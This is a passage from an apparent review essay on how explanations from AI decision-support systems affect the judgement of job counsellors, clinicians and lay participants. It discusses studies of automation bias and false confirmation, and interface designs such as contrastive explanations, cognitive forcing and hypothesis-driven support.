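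The main comparison is between graduates and other jobseekers at the same centres, so a difference in how well the two groups of centres assessed everyone could not explain the result. The counsellors in the two groups were also similar in age, education, gender and length of service. But the large centre might be in a city where counsellors know the employers who hire graduates, which would have made them good at judging graduates' prospects with or without explanations. Researchers could check this by comparing how accurately the two groups had assessed graduates before the experiment.

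The pandemic began halfway through, and even people who registered in autumn 2019 were looking for work in 2020. The researchers adjusted for general changes from one quarter to the next, but this would not account for graduate jobs disappearing in some towns and not others. The counsellors' view of graduates might also have been more accurate in an ordinary year.

The study found a conflict over only one factor, and that factor may not be typical. It also assumes that all counsellors shared the belief about graduates, although some may have agreed with the model. The counsellors never learned which of their assessments had been right, so the experiment cannot show whether experience would have changed their minds.

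The outcome is an imperfect test of a counsellor's assessment, because counsellors also help people find work. If a counsellor correctly judges that someone is at high risk and arranges training that helps them find a job, her assessment counts as an error.

### When a counsellor should overrule the model

Wan and colleagues note that conflict could improve decisions if counsellors know something that is missing from the model, although an organisation cannot tell in advance whether they do. Suppose the model rates 100 graduates as high risk, and 65 of them will stay unemployed. A counsellor who keeps every rating is right 65 times, while one who lowers them all because she thinks the model is wrong about degrees is right 35 times.

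Now suppose she knows that a local hospital is about to recruit. She lowers the assessments of 20 graduates with suitable qualifications, and 14 of them find work. She is right about those 14 and about 59 of the other 80, or 73 in total.

In this case an explanation can help her. She cannot tell from an opaque prediction whether the model has already taken the hospital's plans into account. If the explanation shows that the model counts the degree as a risk, she can infer that it is relying on older records, in which such graduates had trouble finding work. Her knowledge of the vacancies gives her a reason to doubt the model's predictions for these 20 people. A general belief that graduates find work easily would not help her choose among the 100.

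### Biased models and chest X-rays

Clinicians can also know when a model's reasoning does not apply, if they recognise that reasoning in the explanation. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a study of doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to receive AI predictions with explanations and 231 to receive predictions alone, according to The Hospitalist. Each explanation was an image attribution heatmap laid over the patient's chest X-ray.

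*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan account by Malcom and Smith, reports that clinicians were right about 73 per cent of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 points on its own and by 4.4 points with heatmaps. The researchers also tested deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not prevent the loss, even though they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

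To recognise the bias, a clinician would have to realise that the highlight reflected bone density, that low density indicates old age, and that the model was therefore treating age as a sign of pneumonia. She might also dismiss an odd highlight as a flaw in the heatmap, which would often be reasonable because attribution methods can highlight whatever stands out in an image.

Heatmaps may add little even when the model is accurate. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with AI predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5 per cent, but this further increase was not statistically significant. The review judged only eight of its studies, about 16 per cent, to have a low risk of bias.

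### Accepting wrong advice and having a mistake confirmed

A biased model's predictions may lead clinicians to give up a correct diagnosis, or may support a diagnosis that was already wrong. Breast-imaging specialists call the first problem automation bias, which Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) describe in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* as a preference for a computer's output over other information. The second is often called false confirmation.

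Suppose a doctor assesses 100 patients and the AI is wrong about 20 of them. On her own, she would diagnose 12 of the 20 correctly and give the other eight the same wrong diagnosis as the AI. The AI misleads her about five of the 12, which lowers her accuracy by five percentage points. The eight shared mistakes do not change her accuracy, because she would have made them anyway, but she may now feel surer of them and stop looking for alternatives. To find such cases, researchers have to record her diagnosis before she sees the AI's.

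Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts estimated again, this time with an AI's percentage beside each image. In each round they did half the images against a timer. The AI gave no reasons for its numbers, so the experiment tested the effect of advice rather than explanations.

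When the AI's figure was close to an expert's mistaken estimate, the expert's second estimate tended to agree more with the AI. Experts also generally became more confident when the AI agreed with them.

An expert's second estimate being close to the AI's suggestion would, on its own, be weak evidence of bias. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40 per cent and two weeks later, ignoring the AI, estimates 42. She would be 3 points from the AI's figure if it had suggested 45, but 28 points away if it had suggested 70. She would seem to follow advice that agreed with her, although it had no influence. Rosbach and colleagues also report that experts weighted suggestions differently depending on whether the suggestions agreed with their first estimate. This is better evidence, as long as the calculation accounts for how far the AI's suggestion was from the first estimate.

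The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, as it had in an earlier study of criminal investigators. Instead, the timer made experts rely more on the AI overall, but their reliance depended less on whether its advice matched their earlier estimates. Perhaps the experts had too little time to form a firm opinion. Hurried pathologists may therefore be more likely to accept wrong advice and less likely to favour advice that agrees with them.

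Rosbach and colleagues describe a study by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals used AI to assess the risk of recurring ear infections. Physicians almost never changed a mistaken diagnosis when the AI confirmed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. False confirmation can therefore account for most of the errors that remain, though the proportion depends on how often the AI and the physicians make the same mistakes. Physicians have little reason to reconsider when a second opinion agrees with theirs, so the result does not prove that they were biased.

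Agreement from an AI can also make clinicians more confident without making them look again. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), ten trainee radiologists assessed mammograms first alone and then with AI. The AI changed their final category in 9.7 per cent of readings and their confidence in 19.2 per cent, usually by raising it. In 83.4 per cent of the cases where only their confidence changed, they attributed the change to trust in the AI rather than to a second look at the image.

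These findings concern agreement with the AI's answer, but a study by Wysocki and colleagues bears more directly on explanations and beliefs. Clinicians in the study decided whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital or discharge them. According to Rosbach and colleagues, the clinicians used the AI's explanations to justify their initial decisions, but kept their beliefs when the explanations contradicted them. Bashkirova and Krpan found that psychologists who rated their own expertise highly were more sceptical of AI suggestions that differed from their opinion, much as confident property experts had been of conflicting scores.

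### Mammograms with reasons and without

In the pilot study *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) varied both the explanations and what radiologists had heard about AI. The 92 radiologists graded each breast in 15 mammograms from 1 to 5 on the scale they use to report suspicion of cancer. The researchers made up the AI's 30 suggestions, 8 of which were wrong, usually by one grade.

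One group could see only the suggestions, another could also open a heatmap, and a third could open a heatmap and a bar chart of factors such as the patient's age and the shape of any mass. Four more groups had both kinds of explanation. Three of these first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both, and the fourth watched no video.

Radiologists gave the correct grade 78 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 28 per cent when it was wrong. Neither the explanations nor the videos made a significant difference. But the seven groups averaged only about 13 radiologists each, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

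Radiologists with access to the bar chart opened it for more than two seconds in only 9 per cent of cases, so they had little chance to learn from it. They opened the heatmap in 83 per cent, often before they looked at the AI's suggestion, so it may have served mainly to show them where to look rather than to explain that suggestion. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by hand and chosen the lengths of the bars, so neither showed how a real model worked.

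The 50-point gap between right and wrong suggestions probably overstates the effect of the advice, because the cases with wrong suggestions may have been harder to grade. But radiologists' errors usually went in the same direction as the AI's, which suggests that they were following it. Their grades were also wrong in 70 per cent of the cases where they departed from its suggestion, so general scepticism would not have helped them.

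### Trainees and misleading risk estimates

The experiment by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, published in October 2026, tested wrong advice but not the effect of reasons. Twenty trainee radiologists read 15 written reports of fictional patients. Each report came with an estimate in the form "AI estimated malignancy risk: XX%" and a short statement of how the AI interpreted the case and what the estimate implied. No group read the reports without this statement. The researchers deliberately made the estimate wrong in half of the assessments.

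| Correct recommendation for the patient | Estimate right | Estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ten early-stage trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Ten advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Early-stage trainees' median confidence in the AI was 4 out of 5 when its estimates were right and 3 when they were wrong. Among advanced trainees, it fell from 5 to 1. The early-stage trainees seem to have noticed that something was odd without being sure enough to overrule the AI.

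Some trainees followed the AI's advice without adopting its assessment of the patient. When the AI's estimate was wrong but trainees still classified the findings correctly, 19.4 per cent of their recommendations followed the AI's mistake. For example, a trainee might correctly classify the findings as probably cancer and still recommend routine screening because the AI had estimated a low risk.

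Experience may protect clinicians less when they read images themselves, because their knowledge doesn't help if they don't notice the sign it applies to. The written reports described each lesion, so advanced trainees could compare the description with the estimate. In the British mammography experiment, AI errors misled even the experienced readers. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also cite a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions greatly lowered the accuracy of 27 radiologists at all levels of experience, although the least experienced did worst.

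### Real jobseekers and simulated patients

At the job centres, researchers could compare counsellors' decisions with what later happened to the jobseekers. Most counsellors also met the jobseekers, so they could use impressions and local knowledge that were not in the model's data. They worked with the system for months, long enough for habits to form. An experiment with written cases excludes most of this, so it would miss many situations in which a professional is right to disagree with the model.

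In simulated cases, researchers control the advice and know the correct answer, so the clinical studies can directly measure the effect of a wrong suggestion. But a clinician reading a case description cannot examine the patient, order another test or wait a day to see what happens. European guidelines also recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, so in practice a colleague may catch an error that the AI has caused. Because no patient suffers from a mistake in a simulation, clinicians could be more willing to accept the advice, or they may be more suspicious than usual because they know it is a test.

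Researchers also plant errors much more often than a hospital would tolerate. The AI was wrong in 27 per cent of its suggestions in the mammography pilot and in half of the estimates that the trainees saw. Frequent mistakes may put people on their guard, so clinicians who have used a reliable system for years might be more easily misled by a rare error, but such a system also gives them far more correct advice.

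The overall effect on patients can therefore be good even if each error is harmful. Conti and colleagues describe MASAI, a randomised trial of mammography screening. An AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each examination, and it marked suspicious areas. Radiologists with this support found 244 cancers, compared with 203 under standard double reading, without more false alarms. The trial did not vary the reasons radiologists saw, and the change in who read each examination may have contributed to the result.

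Radiologists in the trial looked at each mammogram before they saw the AI's marks. If hospitals recorded that first judgement, researchers could count how often an AI system confirms a radiologist's mistake in ordinary practice, and test whether adding reasons to the AI's marks makes radiologists more or less likely to correct it.

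## Trials of designs meant to prevent explanations from biasing judgement

Researchers have tried to prevent explanations from biasing judgement by changing what an explanation contains, when people see it, whether a recommendation comes with it, and what people are told before or after. Most trials measured accuracy or how often people followed wrong advice. But a design can reduce overreliance just by making people reluctant to take any advice, which leaves their own mistakes uncorrected.

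Suppose a counsellor wrongly believes that a degree rules out long-term unemployment. She is assessing a 57-year-old graduate who was once out of work for two years. The model starts from an average risk of 30 per cent, adds 16 points for his age and 20 for the earlier unemployment, and subtracts 6 for his degree, giving a risk of 60 per cent, which it labels high. An ordinary display shows her these scores. She may take the −6 as support for her belief because the degree lowers the risk, as she expected, even though a 60 per cent risk for a graduate contradicts that belief.

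### Contrasting the AI's answer with the likely human one

A contrastive explanation gives the reasons a model's answer was "high" rather than "low". In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) designed explanations that contrasted the model's answer with the one people were likely to give. Their 628 participants chose which of seven exercises was best for fictional people who differed in age, fitness, goals and preferences.

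To predict those answers, the researchers first had 20 laypeople make 100 choices without AI. Someone who picks one exercise out of seven has ranked it above six others, so this gave 600 comparisons. From these the researchers estimated the weights in a scoring formula:

score of an exercise = *w*₁ × match₁ + *w*₂ × match₂ + …

Each match measures how well the exercise suits the person in one respect, such as intensity or flexibility, and each *w* is the weight laypeople gave to that respect. The researchers estimated a second set of weights from the choices of an expert in human movement. The predicted human answer was the exercise, other than the AI's choice, that scored highest on the laypeople's weights.

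They then compared the two exercises in each respect:

advantage = expert weight × (match of AI's choice − match of predicted human choice)

GPT-4 turned the results into a short text. For Natalie, a 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible, participants read that many people would choose resistance training and that the AI suggested pilates. They also read that resistance training might build more muscle, but pilates would do more for her flexibility. Other participants saw an ordinary explanation, which listed everything in favour of pilates and mentioned no alternative.

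Everyone did five tasks alone, then 14 with the help assigned to their group, then five more alone. The table shows scores on the last five, adjusted for scores on the first five.

| Help during the 14 middle tasks | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the answer the person had just given | 43% |
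| Contrast with the predicted answer | 47% |

People who saw contrasts with the predicted answer did significantly better than people who saw ordinary explanations, by about 0.4 of a question out of five. This is good evidence that the content of an explanation affects what people learn from it. The evidence that they did better because the explanations anticipated their mistakes is weaker. The advantage over a random contrast was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.09), and if correcting a person's own mistake were what helped, a contrast with her actual answer should have worked at least as well as one with a predicted answer. The comparison with people who had no AI is also less reliable, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20 per cent or kept choosing the same exercise, but only from the groups that received AI help.

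The contrasts did not measurably reduce accuracy during the middle tasks (56 per cent, compared with 58 for ordinary explanations) or make the work feel more demanding. But they did not reduce overreliance either. Participants followed 58 per cent of the wrong suggestions with either kind of explanation. The researchers had made the AI's errors plausible by having it suggest the mistake that laypeople were most likely to make, and the contrast then compared that suggestion with another wrong exercise. In those four of the 14 tasks, the explanation gave participants who were already inclined towards the common mistake an argument for it.

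The phrase "many people would choose" could also mislead. In a separate check on 50 fictional people, the lay and expert formulas ranked the same exercise best 60 per cent of the time. When they did so in the experiment, the system presented the laypeople's second choice as the popular one, so someone thinking of the right answer might have concluded that most people disagreed with her.

The researchers measured later choices rather than stated beliefs, so a better score could mean either that people gave up a misconception or that they learned a fact about pilates they had never had an opinion on. People who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking learned more from the predicted contrasts (52 per cent correct afterwards, compared with 42 per cent for the others), so the design may be least helpful to people with the most rigid beliefs.

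In the counsellor's case, the screen would show that many counsellors would rate this man as low risk. It would then give his age and earlier unemployment as reasons for "high", and his degree as a reason for "low". She would learn why "low" is wrong for him, but not that she overrates degrees, because the method predicts people's answers, not their reasons. A designer could instead compare the weights counsellors give each factor with the model's. Suppose counsellors typically add 8 points for his age and 10 for the earlier unemployment, and subtract 35 for the degree. Their estimate is then 13 per cent, 47 points below the model's. Of that gap, 8 points come from age, 10 from earlier unemployment and 29 from the degree, so the text should be mostly about the degree. It would still not address her actual reason if she rated him low because of something else, such as a vacancy she had heard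 about.

### Diagnosing the misconception

Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Mind, Not the Move*, tried to infer people's misunderstandings from their actions. Their system, SENSEI, receives the rules of a task, an expert's sequence of actions and the user's. One neural network estimates which rules the user has wrong, and another reconstructs her version of them. For example, it might infer from the steps a user takes while making breakfast that she has mixed up the sugar and the salt.

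Twenty people tested SENSEI in a video game about making soup. The researchers gave each player two misconceptions, mostly by withholding information such as which key opens a locked door or that tomatoes need careful handling. After playing once, players read tips that SENSEI had selected from a prepared list, then played again.

SENSEI identified 90 per cent of the misconceptions induced in players. The paper's abstract describes these misconceptions as corrected, but the figure doesn't measure whether players learned from the tips. The overlap between players' steps and the expert's did rise from 0.74 to 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. But nobody played a second time without tips, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

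Only 56 per cent of the system's diagnoses were correct. Players reported an average of 1.9 helpful tips and 1.6 unhelpful ones, but still rated the tips 4.3 out of 5 for helpfulness. An unnecessary tip in a game wastes a few seconds, but if the system wrongly diagnosed a job centre counsellor as mistaken, its tip could persuade her to give up a correct belief. The players also had little reason to resist the tips, since most lacked a fact rather than held a belief formed over years of work.

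A system like SENSEI might notice that our counsellor keeps lowering the model's risk assessments for graduates, and tell her that a degree lowers the risk only slightly. She would need that tip, but two colleagues might make many of the same decisions for different reasons, one because he gives degrees only a little more weight than the model does and the other because he knows that the local hospital is recruiting. SENSEI treats the expert's rules as correct, so it would diagnose a misconception in all three. Hiranaka and colleagues acknowledge that it could penalise valid strategies that differ from the expert's.

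### Deciding first, waiting or asking for help

Other designs leave the explanation unchanged but use cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they use it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a similar-tasting one that contained less. In one design, people answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion and explanation. In another, they saw them only if they clicked a button. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds to see them. The study compared these with designs that showed everything immediately.

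The AI picked out the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. The table shows how often people did.

| | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Immediate explanation | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

People followed the AI's wrong suggestions 64 per cent of the time with immediate explanations and 48 per cent with forcing. Forcing therefore reduced overreliance, but it undid less than half of the harm those suggestions caused.

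Forcing did not raise accuracy overall, apparently because it helped when the AI was wrong but hurt when it was right. Compared with immediate explanations, it raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of scored meals that came with a wrong suggestion. On the other three-quarters, the published averages imply that accuracy fell by about 5 points, from about 72 per cent to 67 per cent. If people behaved the same way with other systems, forcing would make them less accurate overall once the AI was right more than about 80 per cent of the time. This estimate is rough because it relies on small differences between rounded averages.

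Participants found the forcing designs somewhat more complex, and people who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. The researchers also warn that forcing helps people who enjoy thinking hard more than it helps others. This was true of the full task, which included choosing the right replacement, but the two groups gained similar amounts (21 and 17 points) in finding the ingredient to remove.

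The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer an initial answer to a delay. It also did not measure what people believed about food. With the button, our counsellor might never see the explanation, because someone certain that graduates find work has no reason to ask for help with a graduate's case.

A partial explanation gives people the reasons and leaves out the recommendation. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) cites work by Gajos and Mamykina (2022) in which people made better decisions and learned more with this kind of support. According to Buçinca and colleagues, the same research found that recommendations with explanations did not improve people's skills, even when the explanations contained facts worth learning. Without a recommendation to accept, people may read the reasons more carefully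 because they have to combine them. The counsellor would see the man's age, his earlier unemployment and his degree, but not the word "high". She might still give the degree too much weight, and she would not see a conflicting verdict that could make her reconsider.

### Does committing first harden a mistake?

Once the counsellor has recorded "low", she may be less likely to copy the AI's assessment, but she may also feel that she has to defend her own. Spillner and colleagues cite two earlier studies of this procedure. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that people who decided first agreed with the AI less often, which is an improvement only if they mainly rejected its mistakes. Green and Chen (2019) found that deciding first improved the joint performance of people and AI.

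In Chen, Luo and Sra's *Engaging with AI* (2025), 108 participants answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes. They answered each question alone, then with an AI suggestion, then with additional support such as an explanation. The AI was right 77.5 per cent of the time.

| Where the first answer and the AI disagreed | Cases | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong, AI right | 481 | 200 corrected (42%) |
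| First answer right, AI wrong | 203 | 94 abandoned (46%) |

Recording a first answer did little to protect it when it was correct. People gave up right answers about as readily as wrong ones. When both the AI and the first answer were wrong, people ended up with the right answer in only 19 of 283 cases. Everyone in this experiment answered first, so it can't show what people would have done without that step.

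In the exercise experiment, people who answered first and then saw a contrast with their own answer followed 59 per cent of wrong suggestions, almost the same share as people who saw an ordinary explanation immediately. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an argument aimed at someone's answer is persuasive enough to cancel the protection of having decided first. People who answered first also felt less competent and less free than those who saw a contrast with a predicted answer before deciding.

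Another weakness of the procedure is that it can make a mistake look better supported when the person and the AI share it. When a participant's answer matched the AI's, the system had nothing to contrast it with, so it displayed reasons supporting that answer. If the counsellor and the model both underestimated a graduate's risk, she would see reasons supporting their low estimate.

These trials don't settle whether writing down a judgement first makes people less likely to correct it when it is wrong. To find out, researchers could show counsellors a case that the model gets right and most people get wrong, and ask only half of them to write down their own assessment before seeing the model's. Suppose all 100 counsellors in each half would wrongly rate our graduate as low risk on their own. If 60 still do so after seeing the model's assessment immediately, and 75 do so after writing down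 their own first, then writing it down has preserved 15 mistakes. The researchers would also need cases that the model gets wrong, because there the same reluctance to change a judgement would preserve correct answers.

### Evidence for and against each option

Miller went further and proposed that AI systems should usually not recommend an answer. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) sets out his framework, evaluative AI, a form of hypothesis-driven support. The system helps a person rule out unlikely options, then supplies evidence for and against each remaining hypothesis the person chooses to examine. The 2023 paper was conceptual, but *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) implemented the framework in software and demonstrated it by showing positive and negative evidence for different skin cancer diagnoses.

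That software uses a measure called the weight of evidence, which statisticians usually define as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule:

weight of evidence = log [P(fact if the hypothesis is true) / P(fact if it is false)]

Suppose 20 per cent of people who stay unemployed for a year have a degree, compared with 30 per cent of people who find work sooner. The ratio is 0.2/0.3, or two-thirds, and the weight is its natural logarithm, about −0.4. A degree is therefore fairly weak evidence against long-term unemployment, and would lower a risk of 50 per cent to 40 per cent. If a degree ruled out long-term unemployment, as the counsellor believes, nobody in the first group would have one, and the weight would be minus infinity.

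On her screen, the hypothesis "he will stay unemployed" would have two long bars in favour, for his age and his earlier unemployment, and one short bar against, for his degree. The short bar contradicts her belief about how much a degree helps. But she would have to notice its length, and with no total on the screen, she could still decide that the degree outweighs the other two factors.

How well these designs work varies between trials. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people made better decisions with hypothesis-driven support than with recommendations or with explanations alone. Those given hypothesis-driven support followed wrong advice less often than those given recommendations, and took about as long. Kornowicz describes the task as sorting houses into three price classes using six features.

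Kornowicz then ran a larger comparison with 375 people in Germany. Each participant saw 20 facts about each of four people, such as their age, education and working hours, and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. The measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the estimated probability and *o* is 1 if the person earned more than the median and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. The AI scored 0.178. The evidence was a set of SHAP values, divided into those for and those against a high income and shown as bars and text. People in the hypothesis-driven group could press a button to open the evidence for either side.

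| What people could see | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| All the evidence, no recommendation | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (hypothesis-driven) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score were not statistically significant in the overall test that Kornowicz had planned, so he reports no improvement. The averages are less reassuring than that. The hypothesis-driven group had the worst score, and a rough comparison with the group that saw only recommendations gives

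*z* = (0.230 − 0.173) / √(0.139²/91 + 0.098²/77) ≈ 3.1

This comparison uses the two most extreme of five groups, chosen after the results were known, so it exaggerates the evidence. It is still a reason to suspect that the design did some harm in this task. People who saw the same evidence without having to ask for it did better on average, so the buttons may have been part of the problem.

The clicks show little sign that people opened only the evidence that suited them. In the hypothesis-driven group, 63 per cent opened both sides for every person they assessed, usually within seconds of each other. However, the experiment didn't record what participants thought before they clicked, so it could not show which side they favoured. They could also have opened both sides and then dismissed one. When asked afterwards how they had decided, people in this group mentioned 1.6 facts on average,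 compared with 3.1 among those working alone. Kornowicz suggests that they had left some of the thinking to the AI, although it never recommended a conclusion.

Several differences could explain why the two studies reached opposite results. Kornowicz's participants had more facts to consider and only four people to practise on, and they saw no evidence until they asked for it. Kornowicz also suggests the model may not have been accurate enough to help. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, hypothesis-driven support was also slower than a recommendation and not measurably more accurate. None of the three studies asked people what they believed about a factor before and after, so we don't know whether the design corrects beliefs like the counsellor's.

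### Questions in place of answers

An AI system can also ask questions instead of giving explanations. Danry and colleagues (2023) rephrased an always-correct AI's explanations as questions and had 204 people judge whether statements were logically sound. People recognised flawed statements better with the questions than with ordinary explanations. Each statement contained everything needed to judge it, but questions are less useful to people who lack the relevant facts.

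Later results are weaker. Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of support, including AI-generated questions about the suggestion. The questions did not significantly improve accuracy (*p* = 0.30), and the researchers suspect that the questions overloaded people. But each group had only 18 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

*It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared several ways of phrasing AI help for people judging claims. People took 18.3 seconds longer with Socratic questioning than with a style called Oracle, and they especially disliked the styles that asked questions. But they named both Oracle and Socratic questioning among the styles that had made them reflect most, so the extra time is a poor measure of extra thought.

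*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks and compared the strategies used in their conversations with an AI to how well they spotted fake news without it. People whose conversations contained more guided questions did better (a correlation of 0.46), while those whose conversations gave away the answer at the start did worse (−0.31). This doesn't show that the questions improved their skill, because people who are good at spotting fake news may also have different conversations. According to the paper's full title, the dialogues built no lasting skill in telling true news from false.

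A useful question for the counsellor would be "Of the last 20 graduates you assessed, how many were still out of work a year later?" If she has to answer from memory, she will probably think of people who found jobs, because those cases fit her belief. A vaguer question, such as "Have you considered his other circumstances?", would be easy to answer with a yes. The question works best if the system also shows her the records, though the records may then account for most of the benefit.

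### Warnings, feedback and explaining the disagreement

The easiest remedy to implement is a debiasing prompt, a message that warns people about bias or asks them to consider why they might be wrong. Ha and Kim (2023) tested several debiasing strategies with an AI system that explained its output, and reported that information given in advance reduced confirmation bias. In the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues, by contrast, a warning that the AI was biased did little more than offset the harm from its explanations.

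A general prompt applies equally to right and wrong beliefs. Suppose the counsellor reads "People tend to favour information that supports their views" before each assessment. She regards her belief about degrees as a fact about the job market, so she may see nothing to correct. A colleague who is right about graduates might read the same sentence and become less sure. A prompt that named the specific error ("Counsellors often underestimate the risk for older graduates") would be more useful, but someone would first have to establish that it was true.

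Outcome feedback, which the counsellors in the field experiment never received, could establish it. Suppose our counsellor is slightly less extreme than she sounds, and thinks 5 per cent of graduates stay unemployed for a year when the true figure is 25 per cent. Among 20 graduates, she would expect one such case but see about five. If her estimate were right, five or more cases would occur only about one time in 400. She could much more easily dismiss the same five cases as exceptions if she saw them spread over two years, so the centre should show her all 20 outcomes together.

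There is little direct evidence that feedback protects people from misleading explanations. In Benk and Miller's experiment, participants were better at telling real themes from false ones after the word puzzles with feedback, most of all when they had hypothesis-driven support. But every group received feedback, so practice alone could explain the improvement. Chen and colleagues showed some participants a chart of their own performance and the AI's over time. They report a borderline effect on accuracy (*p* = 0.09) in their results section but call the improvement significant in their abstract. A chart of overall performance also would not show the counsellor which of her beliefs was wrong. Feedback is therefore a plausible but unproven way to correct beliefs about single factors.

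The same is true of explaining why a model departs from what most people think. The contrasts with "many people's choice" came close, but they compared two exercises and did not discuss the belief behind the popular one. Buçinca and colleagues cite research by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians said they would prefer a system that explains why it differs from established guidelines. This is evidence that clinicians want such explanations, but it does not yet show that the explanations improve their judgement.

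For our counsellor, such an explanation might read: "Most counsellors rate graduates as low risk, and a degree does help. But of the last 40 graduates over 55 who had been unemployed for a long time before, 24 were still out of work after a year." This acknowledges what is right in her belief and gives specific evidence against the rest, which also seemed to be what mattered in the dialogues about conspiracy theories. It also specifies the group the figures describe, so she can check whether this man belongs to it. But if the hospital began recruiting last month, the 40 records predate that change, and an explanation this persuasive could lead her to abandon a correct assessment. The screen should therefore also show the dates of the records and let her enter what she knows about current vacancies.
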